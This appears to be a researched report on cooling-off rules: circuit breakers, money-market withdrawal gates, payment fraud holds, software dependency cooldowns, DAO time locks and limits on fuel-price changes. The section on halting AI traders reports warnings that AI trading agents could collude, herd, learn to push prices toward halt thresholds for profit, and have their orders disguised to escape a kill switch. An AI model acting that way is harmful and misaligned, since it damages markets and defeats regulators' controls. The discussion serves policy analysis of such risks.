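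I would still keep the bands, because preventing a sale at a penny is worth some extra volatility in the minutes that follow. But the study is evidence against the broader claim that halting a share for five minutes calms its traders.

### China's four-day breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. A move of 5% in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% closed the market for the day.

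On 4 January, the first trading day under the new rule, the index was down 5% at about 1:12 p.m., which halted trading for 15 minutes. Within about seven minutes of the restart, the fall reached 7% and the market closed. On 7 January, the first halt came at about 9:42 a.m., and the index reached the second threshold about two minutes after trading resumed. The securities regulator suspended the breaker that evening. It said the rule had not caused the slump but had failed to achieve its purpose and had produced a magnet effect.

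China's two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so anyone still holding shares after the first halt knew that another small fall would stop them from selling until the next day. In the US, the market must fall another six points after the first halt to trigger the second, which lasts only 15 minutes, and 13 points to end trading for the day. The Chinese breaker also added little protection, because most individual shares already had a daily limit of 10%.

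Something similar had happened in New York on 27 October 1997. The thresholds were then fixed in points, and a fall of 350 points in the Dow Jones average (about 4.5%) stopped trading for half an hour. Within 25 minutes of the restart, the fall had reached 550 points and the market closed for the day.

A market that has fallen close to a threshold is likely to reach it even if traders don't change their behavior, so these episodes may not be rushes, although they look like them. If a price is as likely to rise as to fall, the chance that it touches a threshold before the close is roughly 2Φ(−*a*/*s*), where *a* is the distance to the threshold, *s* is the standard deviation of the price's movement in the time that remains, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. When *s* is two points, the chance is 32% if the threshold is two points away and 62% if it is one point away.

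A magnet effect is an increase beyond this. If fear of the halt doubled *s* to four points, the chance of reaching a threshold two points away would rise from 32% to 62%. To show that this happened, a researcher has to know what *s* would have been without the rule, and two bad days in China aren't enough to establish that. Chinese shares kept falling for much of January with no breaker in force, which suggests that the rule sped up the fall but didn't cause it.

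*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a model that shows why *s* should rise. In the model, two groups of investors disagree about what shares are worth, and the optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more shares. While the market is open, the optimists can sell as prices fall and repay what they owe. During a halt they can't sell, and the price may have moved by any amount when trading resumes. They therefore have to pay off their loans before the halt by selling shares to the pessimists at a price the pessimists will accept.

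If optimists value a share at £10, pessimists value it at £9.60, and the optimists own nearly all the wealth, the price normally stays near £10. At the halt threshold it has to be about £9.60, because only the pessimists can set it. Prices therefore fall faster as the halt gets closer. In the model, the circuit breaker lowers share prices, increases volatility and makes the threshold more likely to be reached. The distortion is largest when the pessimists are few, because the normal price is then furthest from their valuation.

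The model measures the harm a halt does but not its intended benefits, because none of its investors need time to check a rumour or find cash. Its account of borrowing still matters in practice, because it implies that circuit breakers do the most harm in markets with a lot of borrowed money, which are also the markets most likely to crash.

### A limit on withdrawals

Money-market funds provide better evidence of a rush, because many funds faced the same rule at different distances from its threshold. These funds invest in short-term debt, and companies use them much like bank accounts. From 2016, American rules let "prime" funds, which lend to companies and banks, charge up to 2% on withdrawals or suspend them for up to ten business days if their easily sold assets fell below 30% of the total. Regulators hoped this would stop runs.

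Cipriani, Martin, McCabe and colleagues (2014) warned in *Gates, Fees, and Preemptive Runs* that a fund's power to halt withdrawals can itself start a run. In their model, some investors who learn of possible trouble would wait for more news if they knew they could always withdraw. If the fund might block withdrawals, they withdraw at once.

In March 2020 investors withdrew about 30% of the money in prime funds open to institutions in roughly two weeks. Under the rules at the time, a fund could charge a fee or suspend withdrawals if its weekly liquid assets fell below 30% of its total assets. Li, Li, Macchiavelli and colleagues (2021), in *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions*, found that withdrawals sped up in funds closer to that threshold. The funds published their figures daily, so any company treasurer could see a fund approaching it. No fund charged the fee or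 suspended withdrawals, so any effect of the rule came from the possibility alone. Funds near the threshold also had less cash on hand, which is a reason to leave under any rules, so the threat of restrictions may not explain the whole difference.

The SEC accepted the diagnosis. In 2023 it abolished the power to suspend withdrawals this way and cut the link between the 30% line and the fees. It required funds to hold more assets they can sell quickly, and made prime funds for institutions charge departing investors for the cost of selling assets when withdrawals in a day exceed 5%. Such a charge removes much of the gain from leaving first, because early leavers no longer pass that cost on to those who stay.

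Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned in November 2026 that AI agents acting for ordinary bank customers could speed up bank runs and overwhelm traditional safeguards, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. A treasurer might check a fund's figures once a day, but an agent could read them as soon as they appeared, and thousands of agents with the same instructions would withdraw money at the same time.

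### October 2025, with no halt at all

Cryptocurrency trades day and night on dozens of exchanges with no shared circuit breaker. On Friday 10 October 2025, after American stock markets had closed for the weekend, Donald Trump announced an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Bitcoin fell to about $105,000 from above $120,000 earlier that day, and many smaller coins lost more than half their value within minutes.

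Much of the selling was automatic. A trader who puts up $1,000 to control $10,000 of bitcoin has borrowed 90% of the position. If the price falls by almost 10%, the exchange's software sells the bitcoin to protect the loan, and nobody has to approve the sale. This sale, called a liquidation, pushes the price down further and triggers more liquidations in an automated loop. According to the data company CoinGlass, exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of positions held by about 1.6 million traders in 24 hours.

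Some of the prices were plainly wrong. USDe, a token designed to stay at one dollar, fell to about 65 cents on Binance, the largest exchange, but stayed much closer to a dollar elsewhere. Binance used its own price to value the token as security for loans, so traders lost positions because of a price found only there. Binance later paid about $283 million in compensation.

A pause during the October crash would have given buyers time to compare prices between exchanges and borrowers time to add money. The crash also weakens the case against halts, because the rush happened without a halt to set it off. But a pause on Binance alone would have left borrowers unable to sell there while the price kept moving on other exchanges, and many would have returned to larger losses.

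### Halting AI traders

Britain has no market-wide halt on share trading like the American one, but the London Stock Exchange pauses trading in single shares, and firms that trade by algorithm must be able to cancel all their orders in an emergency. In her June 2026 speech, Breeden described market simulations that the Bank of England is running with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. The aim is to find out which features of AI agents make them herd, meaning that they all buy or sell together. She said the same work could examine whether markets need a safeguard modelled on the circuit breaker or the kill switch, to restrict or halt all trading if faulty AI models set off a crash.

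The speech presents circuit breakers and kill switches as one possible remedy for researchers to test, alongside writing public aims into the AI agents' objectives. Press reports made them sound closer to a policy. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* listed them among measures "under consideration", and Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* said the Bank was exploring them.

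In his speech *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, described two ways in which firms using AI models could endanger financial stability. One was that AI traders might learn to profit from making a shock worse (Milliken, *Bank of England policymaker sees risk AI traders may stoke shocks*, 2024). In October 2025 Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets then (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). The committee later accused the Bank of waiting to see what would happen, a charge Breeden rejected (*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, 2026). Insurance Journal reported that the Bank's tests would concentrate on herding (*Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026).

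Hall returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 in a speech at a workshop on quantitative finance, listed in the Bank of England's *Speeches* as *Principals and Agents*. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported his warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers. Two weeks later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control single agents and groups of them.

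The committee still thinks that agents play a limited part in the most important financial functions, and it wants safeguards to grow along with the agents' authority, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). It bases its view of agents' current role partly on a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority. Among firms that answered in full, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) counts 105 full responses, so the last group is about two firms. The survey covers many uses besides trading and describes only the firms that replied.

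Nobody at the Bank has said what would trigger an AI breaker. By Breeden's wording, it would respond to a cause, faulty models, whereas every breaker in use responds to price. An exchange can detect a 7% fall at once, but regulators took 147 days to explain the crash of May 2010. A breaker that depended on a diagnosis would halt trading far too late. One triggered by price alone would stop everyone, including traders who don't use AI, so it would be an ordinary market-wide halt.

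If AI traders have become the main market makers, switching off only them while prices are falling would remove most of the buyers. It would also require a reliable way to identify AI agents' orders, and a firm that expected its agents to be switched off would have a reason to disguise their orders.

AI traders could worsen the magnet effect, in which people may hurry to sell because a halt looks close. A program trained on past prices could learn how markets behave after a 6% fall when trading halts at 7%, and sell at 5%. If Hall's 2024 warning is right, some programs might even learn to push the price to the threshold because doing so is profitable. Keeping the threshold secret would make it harder to target, but honest market makers would then not know when a halt might leave them unable to close their positions, and would probably charge for that risk.

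In Project Logos, the Bank and its partners simulate a market in which AI agents act as portfolio managers. The researchers could test the effect of a halt by running the same shock through the same agents with and without one, which no regulator could do in March 2020. They could also move the thresholds closer together, as China did, and see whether the agents start selling earlier.

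## Do cooling-off periods protect payments, software and smart contracts?

Stock exchanges usually halt trading for minutes, but banks, software developers and blockchain projects use pauses of an hour to about a week so that someone can find a fraudulent payment, a malicious program or a faulty rule before it does damage. These pauses work only if someone is checking during them, and they can do harm if they also delay repairs.

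### Why instant payment makes fraud harder to stop

A bank that takes hours to settle a transfer can use that time to look for fraud, but instant payment systems don't leave that time. After Brazil's central bank launched an instant payment system called Pix in November 2020, kidnappers began forcing victims to send money by phone. Before Pix, they had to risk taking the victim to a cash machine or wait for a slower transfer to settle. According to The Rio Times, the police can identify the account that received the money, but by then the money has usually been moved through other accounts or withdrawn as cash.

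Passwords and codes do not prevent many payment scams, because the account holder often makes the payment. Victims made the transfers themselves in 80.8% of the scams reported in Singapore in the first half of 2026, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026*. A caller who poses as a police officer, for example, can talk a customer through every security check. A pause gives the customer time to hang up and ask someone else.

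It is difficult to decide which payments to pause. An investigator at DBS, Singapore's largest bank, said in The Straits Times' *DBS to roll out probing questions for high-risk transfers* that more than 99.9% of transactions are legitimate. If 100 of every 100,000 transfers are fraudulent, and the bank's software flags 90 of them and 1% of the honest ones, the bank holds 999 honest payments, or about 11 for each fraud it catches. Holding every transfer would catch every fraud but end instant payment.

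Four countries have chosen different compromises.

| Country | Which payments | What happens | How an honest payer gets round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, since October 2024 | Those the bank reasonably suspects a fraudster has brought about | The bank may hold the payment until the end of the fourth business day after it receives the order | The bank must release the payment once it is satisfied |
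| Singapore, since October 2025 | Those that take more than half the money out of an account within 24 hours, if it holds at least S$50,000 | The bank holds the payment for 24 hours or rejects it | The customer confirms the payment with the bank |
| Brazil, since October 2021 | Transfers between individuals from 8 p.m. to 6 a.m. | A limit of R$1,000 applies | The customer asks for a higher limit and waits |
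| India, proposed in April 2026 | Transfers above ₹10,000 (a little over US$100) | The bank waits an hour, and the payer can cancel | The payer exempts the transfer or the recipient |

### Britain and Singapore

British banks normally have to complete a payment by the end of the next business day, but the 2024 rules let them take up to 72 hours more (DLA Piper, *Payment execution time limits*, 2024). Under the Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), a bank can use this extra time only if it has facts that point to fraud by someone other than the payer. An unusual payment is a reason to look further, but is not enough by itself. The bank must find such facts by the end of the next business day or make the payment, so the extra time only helps it investigate suspicions it already has.

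During the hold, the bank may contact the customer, the police or the receiving bank, and it must tell the customer why the money has not moved. It must cover interest and late-payment charges, but not profit the customer missed on an investment. Larger companies can agree with their banks to opt out, so payments by the accounts program that paid a forged invoice in the first section might not be held.

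Some firms worried that a victim who still trusted the fraudster would pay through another bank. The Financial Conduct Authority replied that a bank may try to talk the customer out of this. Other firms feared that merchants would treat a held payment as cancelled, withhold the goods, and then receive the money days later.

The regulator issued its guidance three weeks after the rules took effect, too early to report results. It asked banks to record how many payments they delay, for how long, and whether each one goes through. These records should show how often banks hold legitimate payments. They will be less useful for measuring the effect on fraud, because a separate rule requiring banks to reimburse victims took effect the same month and gave banks another reason to be careful.

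Singapore's rule depends on the amounts sent, even if nothing looks suspicious. Suppose a customer has S$60,000 and a scammer persuades her to send S$25,000 and then, an hour later, S$10,000. The second payment takes the total past half the balance, so the bank holds or rejects it and any that follow, but the first S$25,000 has already gone. A scammer who knows the rule could avoid triggering it by asking for only S$29,000, although banks also use other checks.

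The hold covers payments through banking apps and websites but not cash withdrawals, according to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025* (2025). Regular bill payments are exempt. The association's *FAQs on banks' enhanced fraud surveillance safeguards against rapid account draining* explains that customers cannot approve other recipients in advance, and that the bank may hold a transfer to the customer's own account at another bank because it cannot see who owns that account. The association advised people to plan ahead for payments that cannot wait, such as share purchases.

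Scam losses in Singapore fell by 17.9%, from S$500.2 million in the first half of 2025 to S$410.6 million in the first half of 2026. This is weak evidence for the hold, since losses had also fallen the year before. CNA's *Overall scam cases, losses in Singapore fall in first half of 2026* (2026) reports that cryptocurrency losses fell by 43% to S$65.5 million. That drop of about S$49 million is more than half of the total fall, and the hold does not apply to cryptocurrency wallets. The police also continued to see scammers telling victims to hand over cash, which the hold does not cover either. The banks' claim to have averted S$78 million of losses covers the first seven months of 2025, before the hold applied across the major banks.

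The hold also inconveniences honest customers, which is just as hard to measure. In February 2026 Gan Kim Yong, who chairs Singapore's central bank, told Parliament that a substantial number of the payments banks flag turn out to be legitimate. He wrote in *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* that the hold had "already caused some inconvenience", but he gave no figures for the legitimate payments flagged or the inconvenience caused.

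### Brazil and India

Brazil limited how much a kidnapper could get instead of delaying the payment. Police had reported a rise of nearly 40% in "lightning kidnappings", according to PYMNTS's *Brazil Limits Pix Payments Amid Kidnapping Spree*. The central bank responded by limiting night-time Pix payments and stopping banks from raising a customer's limit instantly, as Máximo reported for Agência Brasil. If increases were instant, a kidnapper could make the victim raise the limit and then send the money.

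The Rio Times' *Brazil's Central Bank limits Pix options for night-time period transactions* reports that a customer can ask for the night period to start at 10 p.m. instead of 8. The central bank has kept the limit while adding checks on unfamiliar phones, and banks can now freeze suspicious money in the recipient's account during a review, according to The Paypers' *Brazil's central bank tightens Pix security on new devices*. Keeping the limit suggests that the central bank finds it useful. But the press reports cover only the rise in kidnappings before the limit, and any later fall would be hard to credit to the limit alone because the police were also making arrests.

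India's central bank based its ₹10,000 threshold on fraud records. According to the Reserve Bank of India's *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026), transfers above that amount make up about 45% of reported fraud cases but 98.5% of the money lost. Reported digital payment frauds rose from 260,000 in 2021 to 2.8 million in 2025, when they were worth about ₹229 billion. An hour's wait on larger transfers could therefore protect nearly all the money at risk while leaving small payments and payments to merchants instant.

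The Reserve Bank expects the wait to interrupt the pressure that fraudsters put on victims, but it also lists drawbacks. Banks would have to build systems for queuing and cancelling payments, and the wait may conflict with the idea of instant payment. Most seriously, payers could exempt a transfer or a recipient from the wait, and a fraudster who can persuade someone to send money can probably persuade them to exempt it too. Singapore's banks refuse such exemptions for this reason, though this makes payments more trouble for honest customers.

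The Reserve Bank also suggested that customers aged 70 or over name a trusted person to approve transfers above ₹50,000. Changing that person would take 24 hours, so a fraudster could not have himself named during a phone call. These were proposals, open for comment until 8 May 2026, according to Moneylife's *RBI's Proposed Digital Payment Safeguards* (2026). The fraud figures therefore measure how much money the wait would cover, not how much it would save.

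### Software that waits before it updates

Most programs rely on packages, which are pieces of code that other people publish in free online libraries such as npm for JavaScript. These packages are called the program's dependencies. Many projects install new versions of their dependencies automatically, often within minutes of release, so an attacker who steals a package author's password can publish a malicious version and reach thousands of projects before anyone reads the code.

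Attackers published malicious versions of a set of packages called Nx at 22:32 UTC on 26 August 2025, somebody alerted npm at 02:44 the next morning, and npm removed them within an hour, according to Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns*. In those four to five hours, thousands of developers lost passwords and access keys. Any project that had waited a day to update would have been safe.

A dependency cooldown is a setting that makes a project ignore a new version of a package until it has been public for a set number of days. The software engineer William Woodruff made the case for it in November 2025. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that eight of the ten past attacks Woodruff examined were found in less than a week. A seven-day wait would have blocked those eight. The sample is small, and the true proportion is probably lower because the sample cannot include attacks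 that nobody has found. Attackers can also write code that does nothing for its first eight days, although somebody who reads the code may still spot it.

Renovate, a tool that updates dependencies, introduced a waiting period in 2019 because npm lets authors withdraw a package within 72 hours, which could break projects that had already adopted it. According to *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026), Dependabot, which proposes updates to GitHub projects, and the installation tools pnpm, Yarn, Bun, npm and uv added waiting periods in 2025 and 2026 explicitly to stop malicious releases. Willison (2026) noted in March 2026 that pip, a common installer for Python, still accepted only a fixed cutoff date, so its users had to run a scheduled job to move the date forward.

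When a new version is a repair, a project that waits a week to install it stays exposed for a week longer. Datadog's *Dependency cooldowns* points out that cooldowns do nothing about honest mistakes in packages that are already public. Earlier research by Cox and colleagues, which the Dependabot study cites, linked out-of-date dependencies to greater security risk. A tool could let urgent repairs skip the wait, but the exemption would have to depend on an independent warning about the old version, because an attacker could label a malicious release as an urgent repair.

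### Does somebody else have to go first?

If everyone waits a week before installing a new release, there may be nobody left to discover that it is malicious. Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, accepts that waiting helps the individual project a little, but objects that it relies on other people installing the release first and being harmed.

The strength of this point depends on who finds malicious releases. Suppose victims find them, and somebody notices a bad version once 1,000 projects have installed it. If every project updates immediately, this takes five hours. If nine in ten projects wait a week, it takes 50 hours, and the waiting projects are safe. Waiting changes which projects are harmed, but the total is still 1,000. If 98 in 100 projects wait, the others would need more than ten days to reach 1,000 installations, so the waiting projects would start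 installing the bad version after seven days, before anyone noticed it.

Now suppose security companies examine every new version as it appears and find malicious releases within the same five hours. If nine in ten projects wait, only about 100 install the bad version before it is found. Waiting then reduces the total harm without any project free-riding, except perhaps on the security companies.

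Nesbitt expects the wait to help both the community and security companies, and both probably do find some attacks. Automated scanners recognise only the signs that somebody has written a rule for, as Datadog concedes about its own tool. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* argues that cooldowns "can buy time" but "cannot create trust". Sonatype sells a product that screens packages, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but it is right that a package nobody has examined is no safer after a week than on its first day.

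The objection is a stronger reason to pay for scanning than to install releases at once. A project that installs updates immediately without inspecting them warns others only if it is harmed and its maintainers notice.

### Compound's error and the seven-day repair

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out according to its code. Normally nobody can reverse a payment once it has gone through, so the response window is almost zero. The projects that run these programs often let holders of special tokens vote on changes, and a project that does this is called a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO.

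A time lock delays a change to a smart contract so that users can read the new code and, if they dislike it, withdraw their money before it takes effect. *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* (2023) examined four large platforms, all of which delay changes, and found that each also has a committee called a guardian that can cancel proposals.

Compound, a lending service on the Ethereum blockchain, put every change through two days of review, three days of voting and a two-day time lock, according to BeInCrypto. A change to how it rewarded users with its own token, COMP, went through this whole process and took effect on 30 September 2021, but the new code contained an error that paid some users far too much.

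The same process then delayed the repair. Blockworks reported that any correction, or even a temporary stop to the payments, would take at least seven days. The payments had passed $90 million by 1 October (Morris, 2021, *Compound protocol bug accidentally sends $90 million to users*). Two days later, users had taken about 354,000 COMP, worth over $110 million, and returned 117,000 of them, according to CoinMarketCap's *Compound's $150M Bug Fixed but Two-Day Wait Remains*. Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, could do little except ask for the money back. According to Compound's newsletter, the repair took effect on 8 October after a vote in which nobody opposed it.

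A wait like this reduces losses only if reviewers catch enough faulty changes before they take effect. Suppose a faulty change loses the same amount of money every day, and people need one day to notice the loss and write a repair. Without a wait, each faulty change costs one day's losses. With a seven-day wait, a faulty change costs nothing if reviewers catch it in time, but eight days' losses if they don't, because the repair has to wait too. Reviewers must therefore catch more than seven in eight faulty changes for the wait to reduce losses. In general, they must catch more than *h*/(*h* + *t*) of them, where *h* is the wait and *t* is the time needed to notice the fault and write a repair.

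Cutting the wait to two days would lower the required share to two in three, though reviewers would also have less time to find the fault. The error put at most 490,000 COMP at risk, so Compound's losses did not grow steadily, and the calculation overstates the cost of a long wait there. It also leaves out deliberate attacks, where an attacker who won a vote could take everything at once if there were no wait.

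### The emergency route at Beanstalk

Proposals at Beanstalk, a project that issued a digital currency meant to hold a steady value, normally had to go through a full voting period. An emergency route let a proposal take effect immediately if it was at least 24 hours old and had two-thirds of the votes, according to Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability*.

On 16 April 2022 an attacker submitted proposals, disguised as a donation to Ukraine, that would send Beanstalk's money to the attacker. The next day the attacker took out a flash loan, which needs no security because it is borrowed and repaid within a single transaction. The attacker used the loan to buy enough voting power to reach two-thirds, passed the proposal, took Beanstalk's money and repaid the loan before anyone could react.

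The development team's statement, *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (Beanstalk Farms, 2022), put the theft at about $77 million of users' assets. *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto* (Morris, 2022) gave the higher figure, which presumably includes Beanstalk's own tokens. Those tokens lost 90% of their value after the attack.

The developers had a day to stop this. They saw the proposal and thought it "very strange", but did not realize it was an attack, according to Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack*. The wait also came too early, before the vote, when the attacker had few votes and the proposal seemed unlikely to pass. The decisive votes appeared in the same transaction that took the money. If the 24 hours had started after the vote, everyone would have seen an unknown voter take control, and many users could have withdrawn their money without understanding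 the code.

A project can avoid both Compound's slow emergency response and Beanstalk's overly powerful emergency rules by letting people halt activity quickly but requiring a delay before they change anything else. At Compound, a committee with the power to suspend payments could have limited the loss on the first day, while the repair went through the normal seven-day process. At Beanstalk, a thief would have gained nothing from an emergency vote that could only freeze money.

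Someone must have the power to stop transactions, and a committee with that power can abuse it. DAOs exist partly to avoid such committees. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) reviewed 48 DAOs and found that designers have to weigh self-government against safeguards. A dishonest committee that can only stop transactions can block users' money for a while but cannot steal it. Broader powers are more dangerous. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) describes how an attacker with administrator access at the payments project UPCX removed a seven-day withdrawal delay and took 18.4 million tokens in one transaction.

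Singapore's banks already treat their customers this way. Gan told Parliament that customers can suspend their own accounts with a kill switch, while DBS, OCBC and UOB customers must wait 12 hours to raise a transfer limit, according to The Straits Times' *DBS to impose 12-hour cooling period for adding new payees*. A thief who has stolen a customer's password gains little from freezing the account, and a customer who freezes it by mistake loses some time.

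## What happens when prices may change only at set times?

Many petrol stations and online shops use repricing software and change their prices many times a day. Some governments limit how often sellers may change prices, mostly for fuel. These limits are meant to change how sellers compete or to help buyers compare prices, whereas a bank holds a payment so that somebody can check it.

### How a faster rival can raise prices

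In Brown and MacKay's model (*Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, 2023), quick price changes can make customers pay more, even though they let a shop undercut a rival at once, and even if the shops never collude.

Suppose two online shops buy kettles for £19 each. If both sold at cost, each would sell 84 a week. A shop loses three weekly sales for every pound it adds to its price and gains two for every pound its rival adds. When both shops set their prices on Monday for the whole week, each does best by charging £40 if the other does too. If one shop charges £43 while its rival stays at £40, its weekly profit falls from £1,323 to £1,296.

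Now suppose one shop can change its price every hour and the other changes its price less often. If the slower shop charges £43, the faster one earns most by charging £41, and the slower shop knows this in advance. The slower shop can now profit by raising its price, because its rival will raise its price too.

| How the shops set prices | Slower shop | Faster shop |
|---|---|---|
| Both once a week | £40, profit £1,323 | £40, profit £1,323 |
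| One hourly, choosing its best price each time | £43, profit £1,344 | £41, profit £1,452 |
| One hourly, always £1 below the other | £60, profit £1,681 | £59, profit £1,840 |

In the last row, the faster shop's program follows a fixed rule. The slower shop gains little from a price cut because the program matches it within the hour, so it charges £60, close to the £61 a single owner of both shops would charge. Without the fixed rule, a manager at the faster shop who saw the £60 price would be tempted to drop to about £47 and take most of the slower shop's customers. *Dynamic pricing algorithms consumer harm and regulatory response* (2022) also distinguishes the effect of speed from the effect of committing to a rule in advance.

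Brown and MacKay suggest limiting how often prices may change. If both shops could reprice only on Monday mornings, neither could react to the other during the week, and both would return to £40.

In a letter to the British competition regulator, MacKay and Brown reported that five large American online retailers updated their prices at intervals ranging from a week to an hour or less. The faster retailers responded to the slower ones and charged substantially less, as in the model. But a retailer with low costs might be both cheaper and more willing to invest in software, so the price gap does not show that prices rose overall. A daily limit also would not stop every runaway program, since the two booksellers whose textbook reached $23 million changed their prices only about once a day.

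### Pricing software at German petrol stations

The best field evidence on pricing software comes from Germany, where petrol stations have had to report every price change to the Federal Cartel Office, the competition regulator, since 2013. Pricing software became widely available in 2017, but no public record shows which stations bought it. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) inferred adoption from sudden, lasting changes in a station's behaviour, such as how many times a day it changed its price and how quickly it responded to a rival. Most of these changes came around the time the software became widely available.

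Stations that adopted the software may have differed from the rest. For example, an owner who expected a good year might have been more likely to buy it, and profits would then have risen anyway. The researchers therefore used adoption by the brand's headquarters to predict adoption by each station, because a chain-wide decision depends little on conditions at any one station.

Margins, the difference between the price and the station's costs, rose only at stations with local competitors. In places with two stations, margins rose by 28% if both adopted the software but did not change if only one did, according to the 2020 working paper by Assad and colleagues. The rise took about a year to appear, which suggests that the programs, or the people adjusting them, gradually learned not to undercut each other.

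The German result fits Brown and MacKay's model only partly, because in the model one fast seller is enough to raise both prices. It looks more like retaliation. If each station knows the other will match a price cut within minutes, neither has much reason to cut. The adoption dates are inferred, which is a weakness, though errors in them would more likely hide an effect than create one.

### Why it matters whether cuts are limited too

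A speed limit on price changes should weaken retaliation, because a rival has to wait before it can match a cut. But this depends on which price changes the law restricts.

| Place | Price rises | Price cuts | What drivers can look up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia, from 2001 | Once a day, at 6 a.m. | Once a day, at 6 a.m. | Every station's price for the next day |
| Austria, from 2011 | Once a day, at noon | At any time | Prices at the cheaper half of stations |
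| Germany, from April 2026 | Once a day, at noon | At any time | Every station's current price |

Suppose two fuel stations on the same road each sell 250 litres an hour at a margin of 10 cents a litre. At 1 p.m. one of them cuts its price by a cent and takes 100 litres an hour of sales from the other. Its profit rises by €6.50 an hour until the rival matches the cut, and is then €2.50 an hour lower than before the cut.

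If the rival takes five minutes to respond to a price cut, the first station gains 54 cents in total. Without a rule, it can try to raise its price again that afternoon. Under the German rule, it has to wait until noon the next day, by which time it has lost about €57. Under the Western Australian rule, the cut would take effect at 6 a.m. and the rival could not respond for 24 hours, so the first station would gain €156 before any retaliation. A rule that limits only price rises, like the German one, therefore lets the rival retaliate as fast as before and makes a price cut harder to reverse.

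*Strategic Pricing and Consumer Welfare under One-Sided Price Regulation* (Denter, 2026) shows that such a rule can raise prices even where a station has no competitors. Suppose the station's most profitable margin is 5 cents when business is slow and 10 cents when it is busy, and there is a one in four chance of a busy afternoon. If noon is slow, an unrestricted station charges a 5-cent margin and raises it if the afternoon turns busy. Under the rule, the station charges 6 cents at noon because it can lower the price later but not raise it.

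In this example the average price over the day stays the same, because the higher margin at noon offsets the lower one on busy afternoons, and customers are better off overall. In Denter's model, the average price rises only when busy and slow periods differ so much that the station charges the busy price at a slow noon and sells nothing until business picks up. Real stations sell petrol throughout the day, so this case is a poor explanation of what happened in Germany. The incentive to start with a high price applies more widely, and competition could strengthen or weaken it.

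### Conflicting results from Austria

Researchers disagree about the effect of Austria's rule and about what one of the main studies found. Becker, Pfeifer and Schweikert (2021) used a synthetic control, a weighted mix of places without the rule whose prices had tracked Austria's before it began. Denter reads their study as finding lower prices, especially for petrol. Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins*, cite the same study as evidence that the rule had no clear effect on average prices.

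Laboratory and theoretical work is less favourable to the Austrian rule. When Haucap and Müller (2012) had volunteers play competing stations, the rule tended to raise prices and profits. Obradovits (2014) showed, in a model with two stations and customers who search for low prices, that the rule can harm those customers. The volunteers had far less at stake than a fuel company. The real rule also came with a price website that shows only the cheaper half of stations. The website gives stations a reason to stay among the cheapest, so it may account for some of any fall in prices.

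### Perth's Thursday price rises

In Western Australia, each petrol station must tell the state by 2 p.m. what it will charge the next day. The state publishes these prices the same afternoon through its FuelWatch service, so drivers can decide whether to fill up that evening or wait.

In 2007 the national competition regulator estimated that margins in Perth, the state capital, had fallen by about 1.9 cents a litre relative to cities in eastern Australia since the rule began. Critics disputed the statistics, and supermarkets were expanding into petrol at about the same time, which could also have reduced margins.

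*Learning to Coordinate* (Byrne and de Roos, 2019) follows the prices of every petrol station in Perth for 15 years. Partway through, BP, one of the largest chains, began raising its prices every Thursday and then cutting them by two cents a day. Over about three years its main rivals adopted the same pattern, and margins rose. The researchers did not need a secret agreement to explain this, because the rivals could see what to do from BP's prices.

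The 24-hour rule had made it risky to raise prices first, since a station that did so had to keep the highest price in town for a whole day. Raising prices on a fixed weekday removed much of this risk. FuelWatch also gave each chain a complete daily record of whether the others had followed. The rule therefore made price cuts harder to punish but price rises easier to coordinate, though the second effect seems to have taken most of a decade to appear. Drivers who knew the pattern could avoid some of the cost by filling up on Wednesdays.

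Stations can coordinate this way without a law. Denter cites a study of the Italian petrol market, where large, infrequent price changes served as a commitment that helped companies follow one another.

### Germany's noon rule

Germany adopted its rule after the Iran war pushed up oil prices in early 2026. According to a committee paper from the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, pump prices had in some cases risen much more than crude oil prices, and the Cartel Office had called the frequency of price changes a problem. Stations had been changing prices more than 20 times a day, in seven or eight cycles of sharp rises and gradual cuts.

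Jung and colleagues compared the two weeks before 1 April with the two weeks after it at about 15,000 stations. They measured the margin as the price without taxes and fees, minus the wholesale price in the ports of Amsterdam, Rotterdam and Antwerp, and allowed for existing trends and holidays. Petrol margins rose by about 6 cents a litre, which adds roughly €3.40 to the price of filling a 50-litre tank once value-added tax is included. Diesel margins rose by 2 to 3 cents, but they had been so unstable before the rule that the rise could be due to chance.

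The increase in petrol margins peaked at about 8 cents in the first week, which included Easter, and then settled just below 6. The increase was about 0.8 cents smaller at the large chains than at small independent stations. The whole country switched on the same day, so the researchers had no unaffected stations for comparison, and they call their results preliminary.

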